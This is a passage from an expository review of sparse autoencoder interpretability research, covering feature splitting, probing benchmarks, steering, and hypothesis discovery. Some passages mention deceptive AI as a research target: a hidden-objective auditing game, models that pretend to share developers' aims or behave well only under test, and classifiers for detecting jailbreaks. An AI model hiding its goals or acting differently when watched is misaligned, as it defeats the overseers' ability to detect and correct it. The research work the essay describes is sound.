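Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The widest SAE had features that looked like whole digits from the data, while the narrowest had features that looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like strokes that several digits could share.

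Description length can also discourage feature splitting. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn these two, or it can learn three that never fire together: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The table gives the average number of active features and the average number of bits needed to specify which ones are active, with each feature coded separately.

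| | Active, two features | Active, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (both in 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A and B usually together (both in 9% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Sparsity favours the split dictionary in both cases. Description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together, which is when a separate entry for the pair is most useful.

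Description length can give only a weak incentive to keep a general feature active alongside a specific one. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code for hierarchies that sends "animal" first and "dog" only if "animal" is on, so the animal feature still fires on dogs. If 10% of inputs are animals and half of those are dogs, this code takes 0.569 bits per input, against 0.573 for separate "dog" and "other animal" features, a saving of less than 1%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length solves three problems, including unwanted splitting and the choice of dictionary size. The 2024 paper supports this with toy calculations and tests on digits, which are not much evidence about language models.

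Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about compact proofs, which let researchers weigh simplicity against accuracy directly. Researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every input proves the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. An explanation that gets the mechanism right allows a much shorter proof of a bound nearly as high. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for large models.

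### Understanding and practical success

A person can have a short and accurate explanation without understanding it. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on a theory they find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to people who have the skills to use it. One sign is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the molecular theory of gases can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises.

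On this view, a researcher who understands a model through its features should be able to predict roughly what it will do in a new case. For example, a researcher who knows that features for familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features would expect that Haiku might invent facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has learned little.

Practical success is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. An astronomer can understand eclipses without being able to prevent one, and an engineer can train a classifier that works without knowing why. Success is better evidence of understanding when someone achieved it by using the explanation. In the SHIFT experiment by Marks and colleagues, a person chose which features to ablate based on what they seemed to mean, and this made a biased classifier much fairer. A control would be to repeat the experiment with the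 feature descriptions shuffled. If the classifier improved just as much, the person's understanding of the features would not have contributed to the improvement.

### Detecting concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether training classifiers on SAE features improves them. An SAE computes its feature strengths from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. They could still help by directing the classifier to a few meaningful variables, especially when training examples are scarce or faulty.

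Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token and encoded it with an SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. As baselines, they applied five standard methods to the activation itself. To imitate a practitioner, they used validation data to choose a method for each task and tested it on separate data, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

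With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help when the experimenters cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. To test the effects of wrong labels and new kinds of test text, they compared a single SAE classifier with logistic regression, and the SAE again had no advantage. Overall, SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of the data sets.

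A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase. A classifier trained on the same English examples but using the full activation did better in French, so the activation contained usable information that the feature missed.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each feature's maximum strength over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their SAEs won on 19.6% of data sets, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%. The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results repeatedly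 disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, so bias against SAEs is unlikely to explain this pattern.

The features were also useful for finding faults in data. One seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and the researchers noticed that many of the sentences it fired on were ungrammatical even though a standard grammar data set labelled them grammatical. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the data set's labels to be wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression. However, the researchers found that they could also have discovered the mislabelled sentences by checking where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

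### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test more directly relevant to safety. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, but it did worse than a linear probe, an ordinary classifier on the full activation. The linear probe took little compute and worked surprisingly well. The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

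The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The SAE classifiers had quickly revealed misleading patterns in the training data, and the team removed these before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the result. Gemma may have no single variable for harmful intent, in which case the SAE didn't miss one and the probe worked by combining many other variables. Or Gemma may have such a variable and the SAE failed to learn it.

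Marks, who worked on SHIFT, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than a linear probe. He thought the experiment tested a claim about classifiers in general, that they generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model's true variables might have given them only a mild advantage.

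A DeepMind researcher replied that a result slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE didn't find the right concepts. This is reasonable, and the "living room" feature is a clear example of such a failure. Given Marks's objection, though, these results are evidence against the usefulness of current dictionaries as inputs to classifiers, and much weaker evidence against explanations that use features in other ways.

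In explaining the decision, the same researcher also cited failed attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the small number of convincing successes. Some of those successes had become less impressive. Marks reported that simply deleting gendered words from the texts works well on the task he and his colleagues had used to demonstrate SHIFT. He concluded that the task had been easier than he expected, though he still thinks SHIFT could help where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept.

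### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so steering gets no credit for inserting a concept if it makes the text unreadable. Steering with SAE features did much worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than fine-tuning.

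Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. Whereas AxBench used features that already had machine-written labels, they took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users had tagged them by topic (such as "baseball"), and matched each feature with the tag that best fitted the posts on which it fired. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one for all.

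With these changes, SAE steering scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and matched it on several forums. It still fell short of prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs *can* outperform simple baselines.

Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their original labels, so choosing good features also mattered. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts rather than the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too.

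Jørgensen and Hansen don't consider it a serious failing that SAE steering performs worse than prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model and doubt that it has much use in products. They argue that its value lies in confirming labels by experiment. For that purpose, the rating for including the concept is more relevant. SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting on it, which suggests that many of the selected features do promote what their labels name.

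### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, accept most of the negative results but think they apply to one kind of task. In probing and steering, someone names a concept in advance and wants to detect or promote it, and many other methods do this well. On AxBench's list of 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs did. Unlike those methods, though, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody had thought of.

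Their main example is a study of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, kept the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, such as topic models or prompting a language model for ideas, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same five people ran this study and wrote the defence of SAEs, so independent replications would strengthen the case.

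In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which others assess the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. It did not matter that the dream was no evidence for the ring, because chemists could test the idea in other ways.

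An SAE can suggest good hypotheses even when its features are unreliable. Peng and colleagues point out that a feature may fail to fire on many headlines about protests and still suggest a good hypothesis, because researchers can check directly whether such headlines get more engagement. Missing that many headlines would make the feature unsuitable for detecting them. Researchers need to test the hypothesis on new headlines, because among thousands of features, some will predict engagement in the original data by chance.

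Checking the SAE's suggestions afterwards catches false ones, but it can't reveal what the SAE missed. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model has *any* undesirable tendency, because a tendency without a matching feature would not be on the list. It matters little to someone who wants a few good ideas about headlines.

The headline study also provides evidence about headlines rather than about the embedding network. Peng and colleagues rely on attribution graphs for evidence about networks, such as the one that suggested Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line. Researchers would probably not have predicted this, or Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59. In both cases, they used the features to form a hypothesis and found support for it by intervening on the model.

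Peng and colleagues say their distinction cleanly separates the successes from the failures. SHIFT is an awkward case for them, since the person running it knew in advance that the unwanted concept was gender. The SAE was useful there because it let the person act on a known concept without collecting examples of it. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability will come from cases like this, with only about 35% coming from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He gives the example of a model that might output either what it represents as true or what it predicts people will believe. If the two always agree in the available data, no one can train a classifier to separate them. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, because developers who put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability could usually get the examples they need.

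SAEs should also be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. In a 2025 auditing game, teams of researchers looked for an objective that others had hidden in a language model. SAEs should be suited to this kind of open-ended search, but according to Marks, who took part in the work, semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline. He took this as a sign that people can learn more from a model's training data without interpretability than he had realised. SAEs also take substantial resources to set up, and unlike methods that rely only on questioning a model, they require access to its activations.

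Researchers continued to use features to generate hypotheses in 2026, as Vetter and colleagues did in their search for the origins of emergent misalignment. Researchers at Anthropic also used features, in attribution graphs, to confirm a hypothesis from natural language autoencoders about a model that ignored a tool's output. Features need to be more reliable for checking hypotheses than for generating them, because a method of generating hypotheses can be useful even if it is often wrong, but a check is of little use unless it is usually right.

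### Pragmatic interpretability and faithful explanation

Smith and colleagues began their project reasoning that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The researchers no longer expect SAEs to find a model's true concepts, and aren't sure that there are any. But they think an imperfect understanding could be enough to debug a strange failure or find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

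Pragmatic interpretability judges methods by their results. Joshi and colleagues trace this attitude to earlier philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen. He argued in 1980 that science aims at theories that fit what we can observe, and that we can accept a theory without believing what it says beyond that. Instrumentalists take the same view of sparse autoencoder features.

The strongest argument for testing explanations on practical tasks is that this has exposed weak claims. Reconstruction error and label scores looked encouraging for years before anyone ran large comparisons with simple methods. An explanation that sounds convincing can also survive for a long time if nobody has to rely on it, and a practical task with a fair baseline can reveal its weaknesses.

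Joshi and colleagues object that we can't tell from a method's success on a task when it will keep succeeding. A steering vector may work on the prompts in a benchmark and fail on others, and researchers can't predict which others from the score alone. If they knew which variable the vector changes and how that variable affects the answer, they could work out where the method should fail. Faithfulness therefore matters in practice too, because an explanation that matches the network's own steps should remain correct in more situations than one that matches only its outputs.

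A pragmatist can answer that researchers should include the new situations in the test, as Smith and colleagues did with new jailbreaks. In that experiment, the linear probe outperformed the SAE-based method, which counts against the assumption that a more interpretable method must generalise better. But the result does not refute Joshi and colleagues, because nobody had shown that the SAE's features faithfully reflected how the model represents harmful intent.

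Harder tests work well when people can produce the relevant cases. They help less with a model that might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, because people could foresee the bad behaviour only by knowing what produces the good behaviour. Many people valued SAEs because they hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features, which would have provided that knowledge. Marks thinks those people should now be much less optimistic. He never shared their hope, and treats SAEs as sophisticated clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.
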